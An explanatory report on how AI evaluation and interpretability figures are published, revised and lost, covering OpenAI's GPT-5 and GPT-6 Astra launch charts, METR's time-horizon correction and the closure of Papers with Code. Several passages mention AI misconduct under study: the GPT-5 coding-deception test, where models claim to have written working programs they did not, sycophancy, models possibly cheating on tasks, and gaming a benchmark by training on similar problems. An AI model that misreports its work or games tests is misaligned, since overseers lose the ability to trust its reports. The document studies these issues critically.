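With an error in any of the last three rows, the reader still finds the right feature but sees a different account of it. Neuronpedia's work on the Python model shows how much that account can change while the model stays the same. Its usual labelling method produced descriptions such as "snippets of code", which describes everything the model reads. The team then wrote a new method for Python, which produced labels as specific as "for loop and its iterable". The team also removed or replaced words in comments and variable names that the model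 never saw in training, because they had made the top examples impossible to interpret.

A citation could also include a short test. For feature 25503, the author could give the activations for three versions of one sentence, with "love", "hate" and "like". Anyone with the model and the autoencoder could run the three sentences in a few seconds. If the numbers match, the reader has almost certainly found the right feature and has also seen the evidence against the simple label. If they don't match, at least one of the first four rows must be wrong. Small differences are normal because computers round numbers differently, so the author should state how close a match to expect.

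GLUScope comes closer to this standard than most viewers. Gerstner and Schütze published the text they ran the model on, the resulting activations and the scripts that produced both, so anyone who doubts a page can rebuild it from the start. They also chose a model, OLMo-7B-0424, whose training data is public.

### Auditing the claims built on these pages

A feature that everyone can find may still be used to support a bad argument. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right but couldn't be compared directly because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues argue that regulators and hospitals can't rely on interpretability results while resolving such disputes depends on someone happening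 to write a third paper.

Lan and colleagues are partly concerned about lost records. Researchers often publish failed replications and small corrections in forum comments, on Twitter or on chat servers, where they are hard to find and someone may delete them. For example, a researcher re-examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small with a stricter test and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. The result appeared in a forum comment, so someone who read only the original paper would not know about it. Lan and colleagues want a shared platform where researchers can collect and revise such results and gradually develop the lessons into guidelines for auditors.

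They also propose "source-based auditing", in which researchers break a claim down into the things it depends on, such as a single chart, rather than citing a whole paper. Suppose somebody claims that layer 3 of GPT-2 small contains a love detector. The claim depends on GPT-4's label, the label depends on the 20 passages, and the passages depend on the text dataset and the autoencoder. When someone records that "hate" also activates the feature, the platform would mark the label and every claim that depends on it as doubtful, and alert the people following those claims. It would not mark the passages or the autoencoder as doubtful. AI agents could trace longer chains of dependencies, with people checking their work, and any scores the system gave claims would only be suggestions.

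This would suit safety cases well, since a safety case is already a chain of claims and evidence. The platform would also need the kind of record in the table above. If an entry points to a live page and somebody rewrites the label there, the platform could not detect the change unless it had stored a snapshot or a hash.

The platform does not exist yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it would depend on active users they have not yet recruited. Researchers get little credit for checking other people's work, and one proposed reward, a public record of reviews, may not be enough to change that. Neuronpedia started on a smaller version of the idea in April 2026, when it opened a public index of interpretability tools, papers and replications that anyone can contribute to.

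A more basic objection to this record-keeping is that versioning can perfectly preserve a feature's label even when the label is wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* recounts how features that had seemed crisp turned out to be much vaguer when researchers looked more closely. A feature they took to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

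A viewer's design can also hide what a neuron does. Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron whose output weights pointed towards the word "again". Its activation is the product of two numbers that can each be positive or negative, which gives four sign combinations. They found a clear link to "again" in only one combination, which made up about 17% of cases. Its strongest examples were places where "again" would be a natural next word, such as after "once". A viewer that saved only the highest and lowest activations overall would have missed this, even if the viewer had been archived in full.

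Lan and colleagues list several checks that do far more than a hash to establish what a feature means. Researchers can test the label on inputs designed to break it, report results on random examples instead of chosen ones, and run the same method on a network with scrambled weights. A convincing label from the scrambled network would suggest that the method finds patterns in anything.

Correcting a published interpretability finding usually requires the original model, and often the original data too. In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that InceptionV1's curve detectors together covered every orientation. Four years later, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors, in orientations between those of the known neurons. That correction was possible because InceptionV1 and its training images were still available. Nobody outside OpenAI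 could do the same for feature 5140 of GPT-4, because they don't have access to the model or its training data.

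## The wrong deception figure at the GPT-5 launch

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with a livestream, a launch post on its website and a system card. About half an hour into the livestream, it showed a chart of how often GPT-5 and o3, its previous reasoning model, deceived users. The labels for "coding deception" put GPT-5's rate at 50.0% and o3's at 47.4%. But GPT-5's bar was shorter, as FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) pointed out the same day. The chart on OpenAI's website now puts GPT-5's rate at 16.5%. Anyone who relied on the livestream labels would have reported a rate three times too high and concluded that GPT-5 deceived users more often than the model it replaced.

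### What the test measured

The test uses coding tasks that the model cannot finish, for instance because it has no network access or the task is too large. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions. For example, a response is deceptive if the model claims to have written a working program when it hasn't, but not if it admits that it got stuck. The score is the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive.

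The system card lists rates of 0.17 for GPT-5's reasoning model and 0.47 for o3, which match 16.5% and 47.4% after rounding. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* put o3's bar at roughly three times the height of GPT-5's, which fits the ratio of 47.4 to 16.5, about 2.9. The error was therefore in the label, not the height of the bar.

Another chart in the same livestream had correct labels but wrong bar heights. It showed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real problems in software projects. The bar for 69.1% was the same height as the bar for 30.8%, and the bar for 52.8% was taller than both. Viewers could not resolve such mismatches by always trusting the printed number, because the one in the deception chart was wrong.

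According to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that one slide had accurate numbers but bad bars, and that "on another slide we screwed up numbers". He blamed human error by tired staff working late. That explains how a mistake could go unnoticed, but not where the 50.0 came from.

The wrong label made GPT-5 look worse at avoiding deception than it was, but Tech.co told its readers that the charts made it look better.

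### Whether the launch post was ever wrong

VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*, published the day after the launch, reports that Altman said the launch post and the system card were accurate. Tech.co instead reports that OpenAI "edited and fixed" the post, and PC Gamer reports that OpenAI later put updated charts on its website.

Altman had an interest in saying that the mistake was confined to the livestream. But neither Tech.co nor PC Gamer describes a copy of the post that shows 50.0%, and their reporters may have seen the right figure on the website and assumed that OpenAI had just put it there. OpenAI may also have changed only the SWE-bench chart. Altman's account seems somewhat more likely, but there is little evidence either way.

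A page snapshot from the hours around the livestream could settle the matter if it included the chart. The text alone would not be enough, because the prose of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) never mentions the coding figure. It does report that o3 confidently described missing images 86.7% of the time, against 9% for GPT-5. If an early snapshot showed 50.0%, OpenAI must have corrected the post later. If it showed 16.5%, Altman would probably be right, although OpenAI could still have fixed the chart before anyone saved the page.

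The post's footnotes explain two other discrepancies (a benchmark had changed since an earlier post, and OpenAI had replaced a grader) but do not mention the livestream. When PC Gamer published its article, the video was still on OpenAI's YouTube channel with the wrong charts.

### The 23 missing tasks

PC Gamer also reports that when OpenAI corrected the SWE-bench chart, it added a disclaimer that the scores came from 477 of the test's 500 tasks. An unofficial copy of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* from 9 August 2025 lacks this note, which fits PC Gamer's account. However, the copy may be missing some of the text around the charts.

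The omission matters because GPT-5's 74.9% was only just ahead of the 74.5% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 solved about 357 of the 477 tasks. Its score on the full test would have been about 71.5% if it had failed all of the 23 omitted tasks, and about 76% if it had solved them all. It needed to solve about 16 of the 23 to stay ahead of Claude, so the published scores can't show which model was better.

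Some observers suspected OpenAI of dropping inconvenient tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) lists all 23 omitted tasks by name, so outsiders can run them and check. The post gives two slightly different reasons for leaving them out. Under the chart, OpenAI says the solutions "did not reliably pass" on its infrastructure, and in a footnote it says the problems "could not run" there.

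### The GPT-6 Astra scores

A year later, OpenAI changed scores on another launch page, and this time an internet archive had saved timestamped copies. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) used them to follow the page for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI first published the page shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with different numbers.

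The table compares some of these scores with those on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page as it stood on 5 September. GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor, and Fable 5.1 is an Anthropic model.

| Score | 3 Sept, 2:23 p.m. | 3 Sept, about 5:20 p.m. | 4 Sept, evening | 5 Sept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
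| Recent software exploits, Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |

By 5 September, every score in the table had returned to its original value. Someone who compared only the first and last columns would have concluded that OpenAI had never changed the scores.

The 83% entry for Fable 5.1 comes from Forlini. If it is right, OpenAI changed that score three times in two days. But Forlini may have copied the number from the adjacent column, which is Sol's. A snapshot of the page from that evening would show whether it listed 83% for Fable 5.1.

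An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. The spokesperson said the company had made fixes so that the numbers were its "best estimate of available model performance". OpenAI said Sol's exploit score of 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy, so the company was considering going back to 5.5%.

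Random variation can explain why two runs give different results, but not why OpenAI replaced one result with another and then changed it back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions, and that doing so is better for their marketing. They also complained that the Astra system card did not give the number of items in the hallucination test. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the change from 4.2% to 2% was noise. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty with 500 items, but almost never with 5,000.

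Some of the changes did not favour Astra. The higher exploit score for Sol made Astra's improvement look smaller, and OpenAI raised the scores of two Anthropic models on a health test by one and a half to two points. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised that scores changed around a launch, since the test set-up is often still changing in the last few days. He wanted companies to report what had changed about the test whenever they revised a score.

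### Other copying errors

The GPT-5 system card also contains a mistake about sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. OpenAI wrote that gpt-5-main, the faster GPT-5 model, did nearly three times better than GPT-4o, "scoring 0.145 and 0.052, respectively". Lower scores are better, so the sentence gives the new model the worse score. The table beneath it and the launch post both show the scores the other way round. Mowshowitz (2025), in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, quoted the faulty sentence soon after the launch, so the mistake dates from then or earlier. Long quotations like this can preserve part of a page that nobody archived.

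Mowshowitz also noticed that the card describes three groups of red-teamers (testers who try to break a model's safeguards) and then reports results from three groups that don't match. He asked OpenAI to reconcile the two lists. The mismatch may be left over from an earlier draft, or OpenAI may have used two sets of names for the same work.

Some slips are harmless. In its post for developers, OpenAI multiplied 256 by 1,024 and got 262,114, when the answer is 262,144.

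Translation can introduce further errors. The English version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzle games, as 99.9%. On 10 September 2026 the Filipino version gave it as 99%. The Japanese version had a more serious error in a quotation from Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. In English, he says that Astra beat "our human action-efficiency baseline" on 96% of levels. In Japanese, OpenAI rendered "our" as "OpenAI's", which attributed the foundation's baseline to the company. A Japanese auditor who wanted independent evidence might have dismissed the quotation for that reason.

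Software can also introduce errors. On the Astra page, a footnote mark "1" follows the 99.9%, and the next score in the row is Sol's 7.8%. When a program extracts the table as plain text, it can join the mark to the next number and turn 7.8% into 17.8%. The same fault turns another score into 1330.3%, which is obviously wrong, but 17.8% looks plausible.

Even a correctly copied number can mislead without its footnote. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, explains that Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. With the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. Many outlets, including The Next Web, where Constantin's article appeared, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% rather than its like-for-like score of 62.7%.

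All these examples come from OpenAI, whose launches attract an unusual number of critical readers, so they aren't evidence that other developers make fewer mistakes.

### Checks that catch these errors

The most direct safeguard is to stop retyping numbers. The evaluation software saves each score in a results file, together with the model snapshot, the settings and the number of test items. A script then generates every table, chart label and bar from that file. If the file holds 0.165 for GPT-5, the script prints "16.5%" on the slide, draws a bar of that height, and prints "0.17" in the system card. The script can also fill in numbers in the text, which would have prevented the sycophancy mistake. Publishing a hash of the results file alongside the page would let readers confirm later that they have the same file.

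Generating a chart with a script can make an error harder to spot. People noticed the deception error because the label and the bar disagreed, but if a script had read a wrong value, the two would have matched. A person also still has to choose which run to report, and each of the Astra scores may have been copied accurately from some results file.

Comparing the same number across documents catches some problems that a script would miss, and outsiders can do it too. For example, the system card says that GPT-5's reasoning model gave 78% fewer responses with at least one major factual error than o3. This matches the chart behind the claim, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which has rates of 4.8% and 22.0% (1 − 4.8/22.0 = 0.78). In the launch post, however, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5's responses were about 80% less likely to contain "a factual error". The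 figure is the same apart from rounding, but the post omits the word "major", and the test does not support the broader claim. A checker therefore has to compare what the numbers describe as well as the numbers themselves.

Some mismatches will be legitimate. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5 card that its figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures it published at their launch. A checker who finds two values for o3 should look for a difference in the model or the test before calling either a mistake.

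When a number turns out to be wrong, the developer should publish a dated correction with the old value, the new value and the reason, as the evaluation group METR did in 2026 with a public changelog. The correction should also say whether anyone reran the test, so that readers can distinguish a fixed typing error from a switch to a different run. It should appear everywhere the wrong number did, including under a video. OpenAI still tests for coding deception, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on it, so people may go back to the GPT-5 figure to see how the rate has changed. If OpenAI had added a dated line under the launch post listing the charts it had replaced and what they had shown before, those readers could tell whether the post was ever wrong.

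## METR's time-horizon page and its 2026 correction

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, keeps a dated list of changes on its best-known web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The page charts how difficult a software task AI models can manage, measured by how long the task takes people. The entry for 3 March 2026 reads: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." The correction lowered the headline figures for recent models by up to 20%.

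The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reported that techno-optimists cite METR's time-horizon chart as proof that human-level AI is close, and that people worried about AI safety cite it as evidence of coming catastrophe.

### The 50% time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure behind the chart. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It is not how long the model can work on its own, and models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

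To find the human times, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the suite has 228 tasks and that METR uses an expert's estimate for 29% of them because it lacks valid timings. Each model attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

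METR then fits a curve to each model's results. Alexander Barry gave the formula in a note for METR on 20 March 2026:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The program fits h and β separately for each model. If t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

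Solving for t gives the horizon for any other success rate:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 0.8, the bracket is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 11 minutes. If β is 1, it is 3 hours. The 80% horizon isn't an independent check on the 50% horizon, because both come from the same two numbers.

Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of completing each task of that length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

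### Three kinds of change at one address

METR has changed the page by adding models, by moving to a larger set of tasks, and by correcting its calculation.

| Change | Effect on figures already published | How METR marked it |
|---|---|---|
| New models, such as GPT-5.4 on 10 April 2026 | None | A dated entry in the update list |
| Larger task suite, January 2026 | New estimates from more tasks | A new label, "Time Horizon 1.1", with the 1.0 figures kept beside it |
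| Correction, 3 March 2026 | New estimates from the same test results | A dated entry, but still the label "1.1" |

METR fits each model's curve separately, so adding a model doesn't change the figures for the others, although it can change the overall trend. Barry found that giving all models the same slope predicted unseen results better, and Nguyen and Fithian found the same. If METR adopted a shared slope, each new model would slightly change that slope and, as a result, every older figure on the page.

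Version 1.1 raised the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 5 hours 20 minutes. Both figures were correct for their version, and readers can see where each came from because METR kept the old set online. But the update list has no entry for the move to version 1.1, so anyone who reads only the list will miss the largest revision to the method.

The correction has an entry in the list, but "version 1.1" now refers to two sets of numbers, one from before 3 March and one from after. Meta created the same ambiguity when it replaced version 1.1 of its safety framework with another version 1.1. METR at least announced its change, but a label such as "1.1.1" would have easily removed the ambiguity.

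### How a penalty raised the best scores

METR's program looks for the h and β that make a model's observed passes and failures most likely. It also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that one family cannot dominate the result. Until 3 March, however, the program maximised a slightly different quantity:

C × (log-likelihood) − β², with C set to 10

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results. The second term is a penalty that grows as the curve gets steeper, so the fitted curve was flatter than the results alone supported. Statisticians call this regularization and often use it to stop a curve from fitting noise in a small dataset. Barry acknowledges that there was no good reason to pull the slopes towards zero in this case.

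The effect on the 50% horizon depends on how strong the model is. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the results mainly determine the part of the curve above 50%. Suppose the results show 70% success on three-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6, the curve falls to 50% at 12 hours. If the penalty reduces the slope to 0.53, the curve still passes through the same point but doesn't reach 50% until about 14.4 hours. The 80% horizon drops from 71 to 63 minutes.

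Most tasks are longer than a weak model's horizon, so its results determine the part of the curve below 50%. The penalty flattened the curve, which moved the 50% point towards shorter tasks. It therefore made weak models look slightly weaker and strong models stronger, which exaggerated the progress between them. It also lowered the 80% horizons of nearly all models, so the correction generally raised those horizons even though it cut the headline numbers.

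METR did not delete the penalty from its code. It set C to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

### Claude Opus 4.6 before and after

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to the page on 20 February 2026. AIgazine, a news site, reported the model's 50% time horizon as about 14.5 hours, the highest METR had published, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. Five days later, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said the latest results had turned the mood "from feverish to panicked".

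The figure of 14.5 hours went uncorrected for 11 days. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was already using the corrected figure on 5 March. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts it at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Barry's note gives the exact estimate as 11 hours 59 minutes, about 17% lower than the original.

METR's update list gives the date of the correction and the kind of mistake, but not which models it affected or by how much. Somebody who finds 14.5 hours in one place and 12 in another will find neither number in the list, and can only guess that the correction explains the gap. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions "a modelling error correction" and links to a thread on X for the explanation. That thread may not last, since many tweets in Pew's study disappeared within months. Barry's note, published on METR's own site 17 days after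 the correction, gives a full account.

The old number is still in circulation. On 2 April, a month after the correction, Griffin (2026) wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6 gets closer to automating an entire day* that the model could "reliably complete" tasks that take an expert nearly 15 hours. Griffin's page also offers readers a ready-made citation. The word "reliably" is a bigger mistake than the old number, since the figure describes tasks that the model fails half the time. At 80% success, Barry's figures imply a horizon of roughly 1 hour 10 minutes.

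The newsletter Natural20 also still gives 14.5 hours and the 98-hour upper limit. If the issue predates 3 March, it was accurate at the time. Few newsletters revise old issues, and METR can't correct copies of its figures on other sites.

Databases that reuse the figures can pass on a misinterpretation as well as an outdated value. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its horizons directly from METR but describes them as based on "the longest task that the model can complete". By that definition, one lucky success on a 20-hour task would give a model a 20-hour horizon.

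### What outsiders can rebuild

METR publishes its analysis code on GitHub and links to the raw data, so outsiders can change the method and see how the results change, which a page snapshot would not allow. Setting C back to 10 and rerunning the fit should reproduce the old estimate for Opus 4.6, about 14.5 hours, if METR has not changed the task times or rescored any attempts since February.

Outside researchers Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's method by refitting its results for 26 models. They found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

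They also found that when a model attempted the same task several times, it passed every attempt or failed every attempt in 83% of cases. METR's formula treats the attempts as independent, which would produce such agreement only about 60% of the time. Repeated attempts therefore add less information than independent attempts would.

*How to game the METR plot* used METR's public task information to point out that version 1.0 had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. It argued that a developer that happened to train its model on similar problems could have gained a much longer time horizon without improving much on other tasks.

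None of this lets an outsider check whether the tasks are fair. METR has published the instructions and solutions for only 34 of the 228 tasks, about 15%. For the rest, outsiders can see that a model failed but not whether the instructions were ambiguous or the scoring program was broken. They also can't run the full suite on a new model, or on an old one to see whether its provider has changed it. The scores also depend partly on human judgement, because METR's staff review runs in which the model may have cheated and rescore them where necessary.

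METR has good reason to keep most tasks private, because if developers trained on them, the results would be poor evidence of how models handle new work. The public tasks carry a request that developers not train on them, but this protects them less than secrecy would. To test whether the public tasks distorted the results, Barry left them out. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

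Almost all of that drop came from a few tasks in RE-Bench, a set of five public machine learning research problems. Opus 4.6 passed one of them every time, while Opus 4.5 had always failed it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry thinks the high scores are genuine and show how much a handful of tasks can change the estimate. Because the five problems are public, outsiders can look them up and form their own view.

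Some useful data about the human testers is also missing. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human times and published the code. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger testers had tended to take the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data needed to do so. If stronger testers did take harder tasks more often, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the growth rate could be wrong.

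### The correction beside the other uncertainties

METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling. A program draws task families, tasks and attempts at random, with repeats allowed, then refits the curve, and does this many times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. It has often stretched from half to twice the estimate, and it is wider for the newest models because the suite has few tasks they find hard.

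The correction moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 by two and a half hours, while the corrected interval spans more than 60 hours. The following table, mostly from Barry's note, compares the correction with other changes to the calculation.

| Calculation for Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| First published, with the penalty | About 14 h 30 min |
| Corrected | 11 h 59 min |
| Corrected, if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes | About 9 h |
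| Corrected, adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Corrected, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Corrected, private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |
| 95% confidence interval after the correction | 5.3 to 66 h |

In the 9-hour row, a better record produces a lower score. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks. Under the formula, a strong model should almost never fail such tasks, so fitting the curve to these failures flattens all of it and moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without them, the curve would be steeper and the horizon shorter. The penalty caused the same distortion, but here it comes from the choice of formula, so METR can't remove it by correcting a setting.

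The adjustment for errors in the human times is the least certain. Barry estimates that 80% of the expert guesses are within a factor of four of the true time. The longest recorded times are especially likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. He estimated the effect by adding more random error to the times, measuring how much the horizon rose, and extrapolating back to zero error. He warns readers not to put much weight on the exact results.

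So this number had a larger source of uncertainty than versioning. One of the method's main developers wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Quoting the current estimate of 11 hours 59 minutes without its interval gives a more misleading impression of what METR knows than quoting the outdated 14.5 hours.

The correction still matters for comparisons. The penalty raised the figures of all the strongest models, whereas random error can push a model's figure either way. If someone compared the February figure for Opus 4.6 with the figure for GPT-5.4, which METR added in April, part of the difference would come from the change in method. A safety case that cites a horizon therefore needs to give the date of the figure as well as the version number.

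The correction makes little difference to the long-run trend. At a doubling time of about four months, the time horizon grows from 12 to 14.5 hours in roughly five weeks. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, while a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower individual horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Simple counts are safer still. Cotra reports that the suite had 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. The correction didn't change that count because the count doesn't depend on a curve. It does depend on the estimated task times, but it lets readers see how little evidence there is about long tasks.

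### The page since May 2026

On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice reading "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." By that standard, most of the interval for Opus 4.6 had been unreliable from the start. The notice now appears with the chart, where people who never read the update list can see it.

A copy of the page from August still gave 8 May as its latest update. In it, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measurement, and warned readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. This is good practice because a chart that ends in May can otherwise look as if progress stopped then. But the page's opening described the figures as METR's "most up-to-date measurements", which stops being true when METR publishes newer results elsewhere.

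METR did so on 20 November, publishing new results at a separate address in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the new plot included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

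Newsroom America also wrote that the original plot showed horizons doubling every four months. METR originally estimated about seven months, and the faster rate came from later data. On 5 December, METR's home page linked to both the November results and the older time-horizon page, so "the METR plot" could refer to either.

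## The closure of Papers with Code

Papers with Code was a free website that collected the published results of machine learning models and ranked them in leaderboards. Meta, its owner, closed it in July 2025. Old links to the site then led first to a page on GitHub and later to a list of popular papers on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### What the site recorded

Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched Papers with Code in 2018. Each leaderboard covered one combination of task, dataset and metric. For example, a leaderboard for image classification might compare models by the share of photographs in a particular dataset that they classified correctly. Each row gave a model's score and linked to the paper that reported it and to any available code. Anyone could contribute, and Tian (2019) noted in *AI Study Guide* that everything on the site was "editable and versioned".

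Researchers often cite a leaderboard to show that their method is the best available. Two papers from 2021 show a weak and a strong way of doing so, although both cite leaderboards other than Papers with Code. They concern adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs altered to fool it. *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* claimed first place on a leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A reader who opens that leaderboard years later sees a newer ranking and can't check the claim. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* instead printed the top five entries of RobustBench, a similar leaderboard, as they stood at the time of writing.

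The printed table also shows why a score should be reported with its test conditions. The best model classified 65.87% of the altered photographs correctly when the attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. That model had trained on extra data, and the best score among models without extra data was 57.14%. "First place on CIFAR-10" could therefore refer to either ranking, and both scores are hard to interpret without the limit on the attacks.

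### What happened in July 2025

Papers with Code joined Facebook AI, now part of Meta, in December 2019, according to Meta AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020). *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) quotes an assurance from that time that the site would remain a "neutral, open and free resource".

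Most accounts of the closure come from users or from organisations that offer a replacement. Codesota's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), which promotes a rival leaderboard site, dates the closure to 24 and 25 July. It reports that visitors saw "Bad Gateway" errors and garbled text, and that nobody answered questions on GitHub. On a research forum, cqsyf wrote that users first noticed the redirect to GitHub on 26 July, and that it affected even their bookmarks. According to both accounts, users had no warning.

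Sources differ on when Hugging Face announced its involvement. Coursera, which does not offer a replacement for the site, also gives 24 July as the closing date and says Hugging Face's chief technology officer announced a partnership with Meta the next day. The German science library TIB, in a blog post reproduced under *#papers-with-code* on home.social, puts Hugging Face's announcement about a month after the site disappeared. The two accounts may be describing different posts.

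Not all contributors heard about the closure. In *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*, Arnaud asked on Hugging Face's forum what had happened to the datasets he had uploaded, some of them from a 2019 research challenge. He had received no notice and could find no explanation from Hugging Face or the Papers with Code team.

Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / paperswithcode/paperswithcode issues and pull requests* lists a request that the owners add a note to the project's GitHub front page if the site was closing. Six months later the request was still open, as were an issue titled "Bring back the website" and some spam.

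The neglect may have started well before July. On the forum Hacker News, the user jeffreysmith wrote that he had handled the acquisition of Papers with Code and managed its team at Meta. In his view, Meta abandoned the site's original mission and let it "rot". He is the closest to an insider among these sources, but he gave no dates.

### What survived and what did not

Papers with Code had long let anyone download its full database and copy it freely. The download page was on GitHub and linked to data files on the Papers with Code domain. Ecosyste.ms recorded the size of the GitHub repository in April 2025 as 2.93 kilobytes, enough for a short text with five links. Saving the whole repository would therefore have saved none of the data. OpenAI's neuron viewer had the same problem, because its data was on Microsoft's cloud.

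Fortunately, somebody copied the files at the end of July. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* holds all five, and the table gives their approximate sizes.

| Part of the site | What remains |
|---|---|
| Leaderboard results | 2,250 rows |
| Links between papers and code | 300,000 rows |
| Papers with abstracts | 576,000 rows |
| Descriptions of methods | 8,730 rows |
| Descriptions of datasets | 15,000 rows |
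| Edit history | Not among the five files |
| Live leaderboards | Gone from the original address |
| Programming interface | No longer responds |
| Old links | Lead to another website |

López-Moreno and colleagues are more pessimistic, listing benchmark tables and links to independent code among the information that is "not fully recoverable". The archive contains leaderboard results and many links to code, so much of this information survives as data, though perhaps not all of it.

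Papers with Code regenerated its download files every day, so the July 2025 copy shows only how the leaderboards looked at the end. To check a March 2023 paper's claim to first place, a reader could take the archived table and remove the results of later papers. But contributors could add an old result late or correct a score, so the reconstructed ranking might differ from the one the researchers saw. The site's edit history would have shown whether it did.

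TIB's Open Research Knowledge Graph, a public database of research results, imported benchmark data from Papers with Code in 2021. Readers can at least compare this earlier copy with the 2025 copy for any leaderboard that appears in both.

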